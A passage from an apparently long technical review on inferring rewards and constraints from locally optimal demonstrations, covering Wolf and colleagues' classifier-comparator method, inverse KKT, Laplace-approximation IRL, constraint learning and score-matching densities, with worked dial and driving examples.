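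This advantage disappears if the classifier can use a threshold, as classifiers usually do. The six-unit function v reaches 1 only at 2, 3 and 7, so the rule "accept x if v(x) ≥ 1" classifies every setting correctly without any extra hidden units. The theorem is also about the size of network needed to represent isolated points on a line, so it doesn't show that training would find such a function for images.

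As a reward, v would have one advantage over the constant and spiked rewards in the first section, because an agent at 10 could follow its slope to 7. But all the peaks have the same height, because the samples don't rank them. An agent at 4.9 would go to 3, and an agent at 5.1 would go to 7. The low score at 5 comes only from how v was constructed.

Wolf and colleagues also bound the probability of a mistake on a new good sample, where a mistake means that c rejects the sample or v is higher somewhere nearby. The bound is the error rate on the training samples plus a term that grows with the complexity of the networks and shrinks with the number of samples. Neither kind of mistake can happen if v is constant and c accepts everything, so the bound limits how often the method misses good points but not how often it accepts bad ones.

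### Recognising classes and noise

To test c and h, Wolf and colleagues trained them on images from a single class, such as handwritten 3s, and measured how well each separated new 3s from other digits. Their metric was AUC, the probability that a random good image scores higher than a random bad one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. They also tested whether the networks could tell clean images from images of the same kind with random noise added. The table compares the networks' average AUCs with those of Deep SVDD, the anomaly detector described in the first section.

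| Test | c | h | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit against the others (MNIST) | 94.9 | 66.0 | 94.8 |
| One kind of object against the others (CIFAR-10) | 69.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| One traffic sign against the others | 86.1 | 83.3 | 69.4 |
| Clean against noisy signs of the trained class | 79.7 | 88.2 | 74.0 |
| Clean against noisy signs of all classes | 68.3 | 78.4 | 57.0 |

The classifier recognised classes well, doing better than all three older methods in the comparison on 14 of the 20 digit and object classes, though its average on digits was almost the same as Deep SVDD's. The comparator was often close to chance and varied widely between runs. For the digit 1, its AUC over ten runs averaged 50.7, with a standard deviation of 25.7.

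The comparator detected noise better than the classifier on 19 of the 20 traffic signs in the trained-class test, and at every noise level tested on digits and objects. Wolf and colleagues take this as evidence that h measures image quality. This is plausible, since h is trained on slightly altered images from its generator. But random noise is only one way to make an image worse, and a network could detect it without being able to rank two clean photographs.

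The way they scored h also makes these results hard to interpret. To score a single image, they gave the comparator two copies of it. A correct comparator would output that every image is at least as good as itself, so all images would get the same score and the AUC would be 50. The useful signal must therefore come from h's errors, which vary in size between images. A more direct test would give h a clean image and its noisy version and check which one it rates higher.

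Wolf and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see whether they were necessary. These are the average AUCs over the ten CIFAR-10 classes:

| Training | c | h |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| c and h trained separately | 65.2 | 55.3 |
| Both networks, with only the classifier's generator | 68.8 | 63.6 |
| Both networks, with only the comparator's generator | 67.3 | 58.9 |

Training with a comparator improved the classifier by 4.6 points, which supports the idea of dividing the work between two networks. The second generator improved the classifier by only 1 point. The comparator recognised classes better without its own generator, but class recognition isn't its main purpose, and Wolf and colleagues don't report how removing a generator affected noise detection.

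In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues drew points from 16 narrow clusters in a four-by-four grid. They made the clusters ten times narrower than in the earlier study they followed, so that the data would resemble isolated peaks. The full method's classifier covered all 16 clusters, while a classifier trained alone covered an unstable selection of them. A comparator trained alone gave much less useful directions towards the clusters. Because the clusters were so narrow, the experiment shows that the method can work when its assumption holds, but not how well it works on broader regions of good points.

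### Gene expression and survival

Wolf and colleagues also applied the method to the activity of more than 22,000 genes in 9,492 cancer patients. They trained on 90 per cent of the patients and checked whether the learned functions were related to survival time in the rest. They reasoned that less fit patterns of gene activity might be associated with shorter survival, though they call this argument speculative.

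They paired each test patient with the other test patient whose gene activity was most similar, then correlated h for the pair with the difference in survival. The correlation was 0.076 (p = 0.021). They tested six methods, each on pairs and on individual patients, and this was the only one of the twelve correlations with a p-value below 0.05.

Even if the correlation is real, it accounts for only about 0.6 per cent of the variation in survival differences. If none of the twelve measures were related to survival and the tests were independent, there would be about a 22 per cent chance of at least one p-value this low. This calculation is slightly too strict, because h is meant for comparing similar patients, so its result on pairs deserves more attention than the other eleven.

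The p-values are also doubtful because they imply different numbers of pairs. The comparator's correlation of 0.076 has a p-value of 0.021 if there are about 920 pairs. But for the main axis of variation in the gene data, the paper reports a correlation of 0.047 with a p-value of 0.308, which implies only about 470 pairs. With 470 pairs, the comparator's p-value would be about 0.10. The pairs also overlap, since two patients can be each other's nearest neighbour, so the ordinary formula probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

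Wolf and colleagues also report that the correlation fell to 0.033 when they trained h without c. With about 920 pairs, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.033, so this drop is weak evidence that the classifier helped. The result is best treated as a reason to repeat the experiment with other patients.

### A forbidden setting or a bad one

Whether c or h explains a missing neighbour can matter when circumstances change. Suppose the owner always leaves the dial at 7. The owner may like 7 best, or may want the highest setting possible but have a dial that sticks at 7. In the first case v is flat at 7, while in the second it can have any upward slope there, because the dial won't turn further. If someone repairs the dial, the first owner will stay at 7 and the second will turn it up to 10.

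Operations researchers call this kind of problem inverse optimisation. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) defines it as finding an objective, constraints or both that make observed decisions optimal or nearly optimal. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) shows that the stuck dial is typical of linear problems. If a linear problem has a single best decision, that decision lies at a corner of the permitted region, and observing it does not identify the objective. On the dial, every reward that rises steadily up to 7 leads to the same choice.

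Optimisation theory expresses the balance at such a point through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a dial that may stop at 7, they require

v′(7) = λ, with λ ≥ 0,

where v′(7) is the slope of the score and λ is the pressure against the stop. With no stop at 7, λ is 0. Both Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) use these conditions to infer unknown constraints from demonstrations.

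Chou and colleagues describe a demonstrator who takes an indirect route, either because there is an obstacle and the demonstrator likes short routes, or because there is no obstacle and the demonstrator likes long ones. When they allowed both preferences, using a cost function with only two unknown numbers, their method couldn't guarantee that any location was safe or unsafe. When they required the cost to increase with the length of the movement, the method recovered the obstacle exactly, even though the cost function now had 20 unknown numbers. A sensible assumption about what people want can therefore help more than a simpler model.

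Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from an expert's behaviour. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024), most methods make the stronger assumption that the reward is known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations. If the expert avoids a route with a high known reward, the method can infer that something on it is forbidden. Forbidding everything the expert didn't do would also fit the demonstrations, much like the spiked reward on the dial, so these methods usually look for a small set of constraints.

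Liu and colleagues also show why a penalty can't always replace a constraint. Suppose a direct route gives a reward of 10 and a detour gives 9, but the expert always takes the detour. We could explain this with a constraint that forbids a place on the direct route, or with a penalty of 1.5 for going there, which reduces the route's total to 8.5. If conditions change and the detour gives only 8, an agent that learned the constraint still takes the detour, but an agent that learned the penalty takes the direct route. That is dangerous if the place is a cliff edge, but if the expert merely disliked the view, the constraint is needlessly strict.

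*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that, under certain conditions, a constrained problem is equivalent to an unconstrained one with a modified reward, but that this reward may no longer work when the environment's dynamics or the constraints change.

Wolf and colleagues' method has no known reward to separate the explanations. Swapping the values of c and h leaves their product unchanged, as the two entries of 0.24 in the dial table show. Giving the networks different inputs and keeping the comparator's alternatives close to the samples provide some separation. This may explain why c recognised classes while h was better at noise, but it doesn't guarantee that c will learn the real constraints. If c rejected every setting close to 7, for example, an agent that obeyed it could never turn the dial to 7.

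### From a comparator to a reward

Wolf and colleagues state that their method is not inverse reinforcement learning, but they suggest using it for optimisation, such as in drug design. After training on a library of drugs, c could filter out toxic or unstable molecules, and the learned score could guide a local search for better ones. They didn't test this. If training works perfectly, a search starting from a drug in the library will stop immediately, because the comparator will rate every nearby molecule as worse. The search could still improve a new molecule that isn't already at a peak.

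Using the comparator to reward an agent would create another problem. Suppose the agent earns a point whenever h ranks its new state above its old one. If h ranks settings 4, 5 and 6 in a circle, as in the earlier example, an agent that can jump between them can collect points forever. Rewarding changes in a single score v would avoid this, because the gains and losses around any circle add up to zero, but Wolf and colleagues found v harder to train.

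The method seems to have had little direct follow-up. Wolf and colleagues presented their paper at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2019. The Hebrew University's research page for the paper lists one citation in the Scopus database, though Scopus doesn't cover every publication.

*Perturbation Learning Based Anomaly Detection* (Cai and Fan, 2022) describes a similar, later design but does not cite Wolf and colleagues' paper. It trains one network to alter good examples slightly and another, the classifier, to tell the altered examples from the originals. The altering network multiplies each input value by a number close to 1 and adds a number close to 0. Cai and Fan train this network to help the classifier succeed, whereas Wolf and colleagues train their generators to make the classifier fail. A penalty on larger changes stops the altering network from making the task too easy.

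This method has no comparator, so it treats every altered example as abnormal and can't represent a point that is acceptable but slightly worse. It nevertheless reached an average AUC of 75.1 on the CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 69.8 for Wolf and colleagues' classifier. The comparison is rough because Cai and Fan let the training settings vary between classes, but it suggests that well-chosen nearby negatives may be enough to recognise a class. The benefit of a comparator would then have to be shown on tasks where some acceptable points are better than others.

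## Demonstrations that are only locally optimal

A whole demonstration can be a local maximum, just as a single dial setting can. The driver in the first section, who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route, gives such a demonstration. People often do this because they improve their existing plan without comparing it with every other plan. They may also work through a series of subgoals, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) points out that someone may handle each subgoal well even though the best behaviour for one conflicts with the best behaviour for another.

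### How a better route can reverse the learned reward

Suppose a driver wants to get to work quickly. The usual road takes 30 minutes if driven well and 31 if driven slightly badly. Another road would take 20 or 21 minutes, but the driver has never tried it, so every recorded journey takes 30 minutes.

Maximum-entropy IRL compares these recordings with all four possible journeys. If travel time is the only feature, the model's initial average is 25.5 minutes. The driver takes longer, so training raises the weight on time to about +0.28 per minute. The 31-minute journey now has the highest reward, and an agent trained on this reward would take the slow road and drive it badly, even with a thousand more recordings of the driver's journey.

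Now suppose we compare the 30-minute journey only with the similar one that takes 31. The driver chose the shorter of the two, so the weight on time becomes negative. An agent trained on this reward would take the 20-minute road, which no demonstration had shown. This works because the reward gives each minute the same weight on both roads. If each road had its own separate reward, we could learn nothing about one from good driving on the other.

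### Replacing the normaliser with a Gaussian integral

Levine and Koltun restrict the comparison to similar behaviour by approximating the normaliser of maximum-entropy IRL close to the demonstration. Let u be the list of all the actions in a demonstration and r(u) the total reward they earn. The method assumes that the same actions always have the same results, so u determines the whole path. Its probability is

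P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(u′)) du′,

where the integral covers every possible list of actions u′. For a robot arm with several joints, it is far too large to compute.

Let d = u′ − u be the change from the demonstration to an alternative. The gradient g lists the slopes of the total reward at u, and the Hessian H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how it curves. To second order,

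r(u + d) ≈ r(u) + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd.

Completing the square gives

gᵀd + ½dᵀHd = ½(d + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(d + H⁻¹g) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

If the reward curves downwards in every direction, the exponential of the first part on the right is a Gaussian bell curve. Its integral is (2π)^(n/2) / |−H|^(1/2), where n is the number of values in u and the bars mean the determinant. The normaliser is therefore approximately

exp(r(u)) · exp(−½gᵀH⁻¹g) · (2π)^(n/2) / |−H|^(1/2).

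The factor exp(r(u)) also appears in the numerator of P(u), so it cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

ln P(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ln|−H| − (n/2) ln 2π.

Statisticians call this a Laplace approximation. Its first term subtracts the reward the demonstrator missed by not moving to the top of the nearby peak, which is −½gᵀH⁻¹g under the quadratic approximation. This term is zero when the slope is zero and negative otherwise. The second term is larger when the peak is sharper, because nearby alternatives are then clearly worse than the demonstration. The last term is a constant. Fitting the reward means choosing its parameters to maximise the sum of this expression over the demonstrations.

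The height r(u) does not appear in the result. If the learned reward gave a distant path a million points, the exact normaliser would become enormous and the demonstration's probability would fall almost to zero, but the approximation would stay the same. The method can therefore learn from someone who has overlooked a better route, but the formula also does not penalise a spurious maximum far from the demonstrations. Levine and Koltun acknowledge a related drawback, that their method learns less from each example than older methods do when the examples are globally optimal.

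### One peak for three settings

Consider a dial that can stop anywhere, and suppose its reward has a single peak:

r(u) = −k(u − m)²/2,

where m is the position of the peak and k its sharpness. The slope is −k(u − m) and the second derivative is −k, so the log probability of one observed setting is

−½k(u − m)² + ½ln k − ½ln 2π.

If we have only seen the owner leave the dial at 7, the best m is 7, which makes the first term zero. The second term then grows without limit as k increases, so the fitted reward becomes an infinitely narrow spike.

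With samples at 2, 3 and 7, one peak has to account for all three. The best m is their average, 4. The squared distances from 4 are 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 14, so the total log probability is −7k + 1.5 ln k plus a constant. Setting its derivative to zero gives k = 3/14, or about 0.21. The reward is highest at 4, where the owner never left the dial, and settings 1 and 7 score equally. Although the method assumes that each demonstration is close to a local maximum, it treats any remaining distance as noise, so none of the samples has to be at a peak. (The similar fit in the section on inverse reinforcement learning put the peak at 3.8 because that dial ended at 0 and 10, whereas the Gaussian integral continues past both ends.)

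A more flexible reward could have a separate peak at each sample. All three slopes would then be zero, and ½ln k would again grow without limit, giving three spikes instead of one hump at 4. The result therefore depends on which reward functions we allow. The approximation is also inaccurate for the three spikes. Equal, narrow peaks share the probability, so the true density at each sample is a third of what the formula gives.

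Levine and Koltun tried two kinds of reward function. The linear one is a weighted sum of features that the user supplies. The nonlinear one uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that tends to assign similar rewards to states with similar features.

### Starting in a valley

The logarithm of |−H| is undefined when the determinant isn't positive, which can happen if the initial reward puts an example in a valley. In the dial example, a second derivative of +3 would require the logarithm of −3. A good final reward would avoid this, but the fitting procedure must also start from a reward for which the logarithm is defined.

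Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature with a slope of zero everywhere and a Hessian of minus the identity matrix. No real function has both properties, so this amounts to placing an artificial bump at each example. They double the feature's weight until the reward curves downwards in every direction at every example. In the dial example, if the weight starts at 1, two doublings bring it to 4 and the reward's second derivative to −1.

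The artificial bumps then have to go, but removing them too quickly can make the calculation unstable. The procedure therefore maximises the log probability in rounds, each time adding

−½μw² + λw,

where w is the weight of the dummy feature. After each round, λ is replaced by λ − μw, and μ is multiplied by ten if w has not fallen. Suppose μ is 1, λ is 0 and the first round ends with w = 0.5. In the next round λ is −0.5, which directly penalises whatever weight is left. Once w reaches zero, the learned reward has to curve downwards at the examples without help.

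### Navigation, robot arms and driving

The most relevant test of the method used simulated navigation on a plane. The true reward had a peak in the centre with four pits around it, and it penalised large steps. The learners received 25 evenly spaced bump-shaped features and the squared size of each step. Levine and Koltun gave them between 4 and 64 examples, which were either globally or only locally optimal. They created the locally optimal ones by starting with random actions and improving them until small changes no longer helped.

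They then planned the best paths under each learned reward from 32 new starting points, and measured how much less true reward these paths collected than the best possible paths. Both variants of their method converged to the correct behaviour with either kind of example. Maximum-entropy IRL and OptV, a method that learns a value function directly, did not converge when the examples were only locally optimal, even with 64 of them.

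This is good evidence that assuming global optimality can do lasting damage, but other problems explain part of the gap. Maximum-entropy IRL had to divide the plane into a grid, which introduced errors, and OptV generalised poorly to new places. The 25 features also suited the true reward well, so slopes measured near the examples could determine its shape elsewhere, as in the road example, where a minute counted the same on both roads.

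In the robot-arm test, the examples were globally optimal, and the reward depended on the position of the arm's tip. When the learners received only the tip's coordinates instead of the 25 bumps, only the nonlinear variant learned the reward. With the 25 bumps, Levine and Koltun increased the number of links from 2 to 8, which raised the number of state variables from 4 to 16. The learned rewards did not get noticeably worse, but maximum-entropy IRL became impractical with more than two links.

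In the driving test, people drove a simulated car in three styles, and the nonlinear variant learned a reward for each style from 13-second recordings. The table compares the driving that each reward produced with new recordings of human driving from the same starting points. "Behind" and "in front" mean within two car lengths of another car.

| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Seconds behind | Seconds in front |
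|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgating | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

Levine and Koltun describe the learned driving as closely similar to the human driving. That is fair for the aggressive style, but the learned tailgater drove about 18 km/h slower than the human drivers and was never in front of another car. The three styles are clearly distinct, so the rewards captured what separates them. Since nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, the test can't show whether the learned rewards are right in other situations.

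### Other ways to stay close to the demonstration

Later methods keep the local comparison but make it differently. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013) also requires only locally optimal demonstrations. According to a later review, the method compares each demonstration with paths sampled around it, so it doesn't need second derivatives. *Diversity in Action* (2020) applies the Laplace approximation to several interacting agents, each with its own reward.

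*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) questions whether the approximation is accurate for complicated rewards. It instead generates alternatives by Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves a path uphill on the learned reward while adding random noise. A sampler that explored every possible path would remove the approximation error, but it would bring back the comparison with better routes the demonstrator overlooked.

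The 2025 paper on convex optimisation deals with subgoals by splitting a demonstration into segments and learning a separate reward for each segment. It requires each segment to be optimal only among the states visited during that segment. On a trip to work via a petrol station, the first reward could therefore favour the petrol station even though the driver later leaves it. Someone has to choose the boundaries between segments, and the method doesn't produce a single reward for the whole trip.

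*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies when the behaviour of several demonstrators, suboptimal to different degrees, is enough to recover rewards under which a better, unseen policy would be optimal. Knowing that one demonstrator is better than another adds information that a set of equally good examples lacks.

### Conditions on slope and curvature

We can also require the slope to be zero at the demonstration without modelling probabilities. *Inverse KKT* (Englert, Vien and Toussaint, 2017) does this for robots that have to touch objects. It models the cost of a task, which is the negative of reward, as a weighted sum of squared features. Under the KKT conditions from the previous section, the constraints must balance any remaining slope of the cost at a local optimum. The method chooses the weights that minimize the unbalanced slope at the demonstration.

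Suppose the cost of a dial setting is a(u − 3)² + b(u − 7)², and the owner leaves the dial at 4. For 4 to be a local optimum, the slope there, 2a − 6b, must be zero, so a must be three times b. But a = b = 0 also meets this condition, and it gives the useless constant reward again. Englert and colleagues rule it out by requiring the weights to add up to 1, which gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. The single-peak reward has the same problem. With samples at 2, 3 and 7, the sum of the squared slopes is 14k², which is smallest when k is 0. In the Laplace approximation, the term ½ln k prevents this by favouring sharper peaks.

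With this requirement, finding the weights is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. For a simulated hand sliding a box across a table, the method took 49 seconds to learn from three demonstrations. A method that repeatedly planned the whole movement with different weights took 7,117 seconds and ended with a larger error.

Englert and colleagues also compared their method, inverse KKT, with Levine and Koltun's on a simple task in which a moving point had to touch a line along the way. Both methods learned from four motions and then planned eight new ones. Their errors were similar, at 0.47 for inverse KKT and 0.65 for Levine and Koltun's method. The inverse KKT motions touched the line almost exactly, but Levine and Koltun's method missed it by about 0.001 because it has no constraints and had to treat contact with the line as one more feature to trade off.

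The main weakness of inverse KKT is its sensitivity to noise. When Englert and colleagues added random errors to demonstrations of a reaching task, the robot no longer came within a centimetre of the target once the standard deviation of the errors exceeded 0.00002. They conclude that the method is suitable only for optimal demonstrations, which excludes most unprocessed recordings of people.

Constraints can also leave too many unknowns. When a dial is at its stop, the slope of the reward equals the pressure against the stop, and we know neither. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to set the pressure to zero for every constraint the demonstrator wasn't touching. Demonstrations therefore reveal the most about the reward where the demonstrator was free to move either way.

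*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) applies conditions on slope and curvature to the policy rather than to a single path. The method first fits a policy with adjustable parameters to the demonstrations. If the expert's policy is optimal, a small change to these parameters should not increase the expected reward, so the gradient of that reward must be zero. The method then constructs the set of rewards that satisfy this condition, without requiring the user to supply reward features.

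This set is large. Even with the most flexible policy, it has at least as many degrees of freedom as there are states, consistent with the shaping ambiguity described earlier. It also includes rewards for which the expert's policy is a minimum. Metelli and colleagues therefore look for a reward whose Hessian is negative, so that any change to the policy makes the policy worse, and among these they prefer the one that penalises changes most strongly. Like Ng and Russell, they have to limit the reward's overall size.

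In a simulated taxi task with 100 expert trajectories, agents learned faster from this reward than from the true one. This is probably because the method uses the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state, so the agent gets immediate feedback instead of waiting for the passenger to arrive. But this is also the shaped reward from the rewired dial example, so it may be a poor choice for a new environment.

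### Learning where the demonstrator could not go

Local optimality also limits what we can infer about constraints from demonstrations. Suppose we know the owner prefers higher settings but always leaves the dial at 7. If the owner compared every setting, everything above 7 must be forbidden. But if the owner only tried settings close to 7, a narrow forbidden range just above 7 would explain the choice, and 8, 9 and 10 may all be permitted.

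Chou and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With the same initial assumptions about the shape of the constraints, locally optimal demonstrations can never show that more states are unsafe than globally optimal ones can. In one of their examples, two paths go around a box. If both paths are globally optimal, any shorter path must be blocked, so part of the box's interior is unsafe. If they are only locally optimal, a line with no thickness would explain them equally well. In another example, the box touches the paths in more places and can be recovered exactly whether the paths are assumed to be locally or globally optimal.

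Assuming only local optimality is safer, however, because a method that assumes global optimality will mark a shorter path as forbidden even if the demonstrator merely overlooked it. Chou and colleagues call a state guaranteed unsafe only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations forbids it. To check a state, they use a solver to search for a consistent constraint that permits it. If none exists, the state is guaranteed unsafe. They prove that these guarantees are correct if the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal and the assumed family of constraints includes the true one.

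Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot bartender with seven joints, which had to avoid the furniture, keep drinks upright and leave space around the customer. The method took 17 seconds to recover all 15 unknown constraint parameters from five imperfect human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. An earlier method that sampled shorter paths and assumed they were unsafe failed to learn that the bar top and cabinet were obstacles. In a second test, Chou and colleagues used six computer-generated flights to learn a drone's constraints, which had 23 unknown parameters. Both tests required exact equations for how the robot moves.

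*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) extracts the whole set of constraints and costs that could explain the demonstrations, and uses that set to plan while the true constraint is uncertain. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) applies the KKT conditions to points that it tracks in camera images, so it doesn't need direct measurements of every object's position.

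Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use the demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, so they do not need exact equations for its motion. Their method, CF-KKT, represents the constraint with a neural network, which it trains on the demonstrations using a KKT-based loss. Because the demonstrations contain only permitted behaviour, the method also generates its own examples of forbidden behaviour.

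The method takes a short piece of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly, and predicts the result with the learned model. If the altered version earns more reward than the original, the method assumes the demonstrator had a reason to avoid it and trains the network to mark it as forbidden. On the stuck dial, 7.1 would earn more than 7, so the network would learn to mark 7.1 as forbidden. The method uses the reward to find these contrasting examples, so the reward has to be known in advance.

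In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT located the forbidden regions much better than ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from extra recordings that might include violations. The overlap between the predicted and true regions averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. Zhang and colleagues then used the learned constraints to train five simulated robots. Violations were between 35 and 97 per cent lower than with ICSDICE, though some robots earned less reward. A four-legged robot broke its constraint on 2.8 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 87.5 with ICSDICE, but earned a reward of 1,130 instead of 1,257.

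The argument for the generated examples is weaker than the results might suggest. Zhang and colleagues' proof that an improved version must break a constraint holds only when the demonstration is globally optimal and the predictions are exact, and they don't expect either condition in practice. Small changes over a few steps make mistakes less likely, because a locally optimal demonstrator has already ruled out nearby improvements. But for the driver with the 30-minute journey, a change large enough to reach the 20-minute road would make the network mark that road as forbidden.

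## Rewards from probability densities and their gradients

We could estimate the probability density of good states and use its logarithm as the reward. Unlike CF-KKT, this doesn't require generating bad examples, because the density must add up to 1 over all states, so raising it at some states lowers it at others. But the sum over all states is usually too large to compute, and the most probable state may not be the best one.

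### When the log density works as a reward

Suppose the owner leaves the dial at 7 half the time, at 3 30 per cent of the time and at 2 the other 20 per cent. The log probabilities of these settings are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, and that of every other setting is minus infinity. An agent rewarded with these log probabilities does best by always choosing 7, so it doesn't behave like the owner.

Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, show what is missing. Let p be the expert's distribution over states and actions and q the agent's. The KL divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is 0 only when they are equal, satisfies

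−KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln p] + H(q).

The first term on the right is the agent's average reward when the reward is the log density. The second is the entropy of the states and actions the agent visits. An agent that always chooses 7 gets −0.69 from the first term and 0 from the second. An agent that copies the owner's proportions gets −1.03 from the first and 1.03 from the second, for a total of 0, the highest possible. So the log density leads to imitation only if the agent is also rewarded for entropy.

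This bonus differs from the one in maximum causal entropy IRL, which favours random actions. Kim and colleagues point out that pressing buttons at random in a video game rarely unlocks a new level, so random actions can produce very little variety in the states reached. They maximise a lower bound on the entropy of the visited states, because the entropy itself is hard to compute. The bound combines the randomness of the actions with how well each state predicts the next.

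The log density can also be the right reward without the bonus. If the owner chooses settings directly, with probability proportional to exp(r), then ln p = r − ln Z, so the log density is the true reward plus a constant. But most demonstrators pass through some states only to reach others. Suppose each recording shows nine seconds of holding a key against a lock and one second of turning it. The log density of holding the key is then ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than that of turning it. An agent that maximises the log density will never open the door, because it confuses means with ends, as described in the first section.

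### Fitting slopes instead of heights

Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, found a way to fit a density p(x) = exp(r(x))/Z without computing Z, the sum of exp(r(x)) over all states. The gradient of ln p equals the gradient of r, because Z does not depend on x. Statisticians call this gradient the score, s(x), which is unrelated to a classifier's scores. Score matching fits the model by minimising the average of ½‖s − s_data‖², where s_data is the gradient of the data's own log density.

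We don't know s_data, but it turns out not to matter. Expanding the square gives ½‖s‖², a constant, and the cross term −E[s · s_data]. In one dimension, s_data is p′/p, so the cross term is −∫ s p′ dx. Integrating by parts turns this into ∫ s′ p dx, the average slope of s, as long as s times p vanishes at both ends. The objective in any number of dimensions is therefore the average over the examples of

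½‖s(x)‖² + div s(x),

where the divergence, div s, adds up how fast each component of s changes in its own direction.

The first term is smallest when the reward is flat at every example. The second is the reward's total curvature, which is lowest when the reward curves sharply downwards. As Hyvärinen observes, the objective therefore favours rewards with the steepest possible maximum at each example. So it, too, pushes towards making the examples local maxima, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

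On the dial that can stop anywhere, take the single peak r(u) = −k(u − m)²/2 again. Here s is −k(u − m) and its slope is −k. With samples at 2, 3 and 7, the best m is again 4, and the average squared distance from it is 14/3. The objective is

(7/3)k² − k,

which is lowest at k = 3/14, the value the Laplace likelihood gave in the previous section. Its value there is −0.107. The constant reward has k = 0 and a value of 0, so score matching rejects it using only good examples. But if every sample can have a peak of its own, the first term is 0 and the objective is −k. Peaks with k = 100 give −100, and sharper ones give a lower value still, so the fit again ends in three infinitely narrow spikes.

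### Blurring the data

Adding random noise to the examples removes the advantage of narrow spikes. Denoising score matching moves each example x to a noisy point x̃, using Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and trains s to minimise the average of

½‖s(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ²‖².

The target points from the noisy example back to the original. With σ = 0.5, a noisy setting of 6.6 almost certainly came from 7, so s(6.6) should be about (7 − 6.6)/0.5² = 1.6, meaning the reward increases towards 7. Lecture notes from the University of Washington derive this objective from ordinary score matching on the noisy data, so the two objectives have the same solution.

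For three samples, the solution is the gradient of the log density of three overlapping bell curves. The second derivative of that log density is never below −1/σ², or −4 when σ is 0.5, which limits how sharp the peaks can get. Someone has to choose σ, because the spikes return as it approaches 0 and neighbouring peaks merge when it is large.

The noise also determines where the reward is reliable. When σ is 0.5, setting 10 is six standard deviations from 7, so training would almost never produce a noisy point there, and the network's slope at 10 would be an extrapolation.

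*Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) used this technique to separate reward learning from policy learning. It first trains a network to estimate the energy of the expert's data, which is the negative log density up to a constant. It then builds a reward from that energy and keeps the reward fixed while the agent learns. Unlike a GAIL discriminator, this reward doesn't become flat when the agent succeeds, but it is based on the density of the blurred data rather than the original.

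### A sample is rarely at the peak

Suppose somebody sets 100 dials. The best position for each dial is 0, and each setting varies around it with a standard deviation of 1. The joint log density of the settings x is −½‖x‖² plus a constant, where ‖x‖ is their distance from the best combination.

Each of the 100 dials adds 1 to the average of ‖x‖², so that average is 100. A typical sample therefore lies about 10 units from the peak, and its log density is about 50 below the maximum. The density at the peak is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the density at a typical sample. Yet fewer than one sample in ten trillion falls within 5 units of the peak, because that region has so little volume. A thin shell at distance 10 has 2⁹⁹ times the volume of an equally thin one at distance 5, which far outweighs its lower density. With one dial, the log density averages only 0.5 below the maximum, so the problem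 is not visible in the small examples used so far.

Two independent samples are typically about 14 units apart, further than either is from the peak. A reward with a separate maximum at each sample would therefore be badly wrong. The true maximum is close to the average of many samples, at a combination of dial settings the person has never produced. An agent that chose this combination would do better than any demonstration.

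In image generation, going to the peak of the density isn't always a good idea. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise at many noise levels, and it generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, stopped this process partway and finished it with a procedure that steers towards more probable images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they compared the results with 512 ordinary completions at each of several stopping points, and no ordinary completion was more probable than the steered one.

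The very probable images looked nothing like good photographs. Stopping early, with a lot of noise left, produced blank images. Stopping later produced cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons, and stopping near the end produced blurry pictures. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised their probability, and that stronger blurring raised it more.

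Simplicity seems to explain much of this. Across 1,344 images, the model's log density had a 97 per cent correlation with the simplicity of the image, measured by how small the compressed file was. The images were 192 photographs at seven levels of blur, including none, so the correlation partly reflects the blurring and might be weaker among sharp photographs. Still, a robot rewarded with the log density of its camera images might get more reward by putting the lens out of focus. Wolf and colleagues assume that a real picture is better than slightly altered versions of it. If "better" means more probable, that assumption also fails here, at least when the alteration is a blur.

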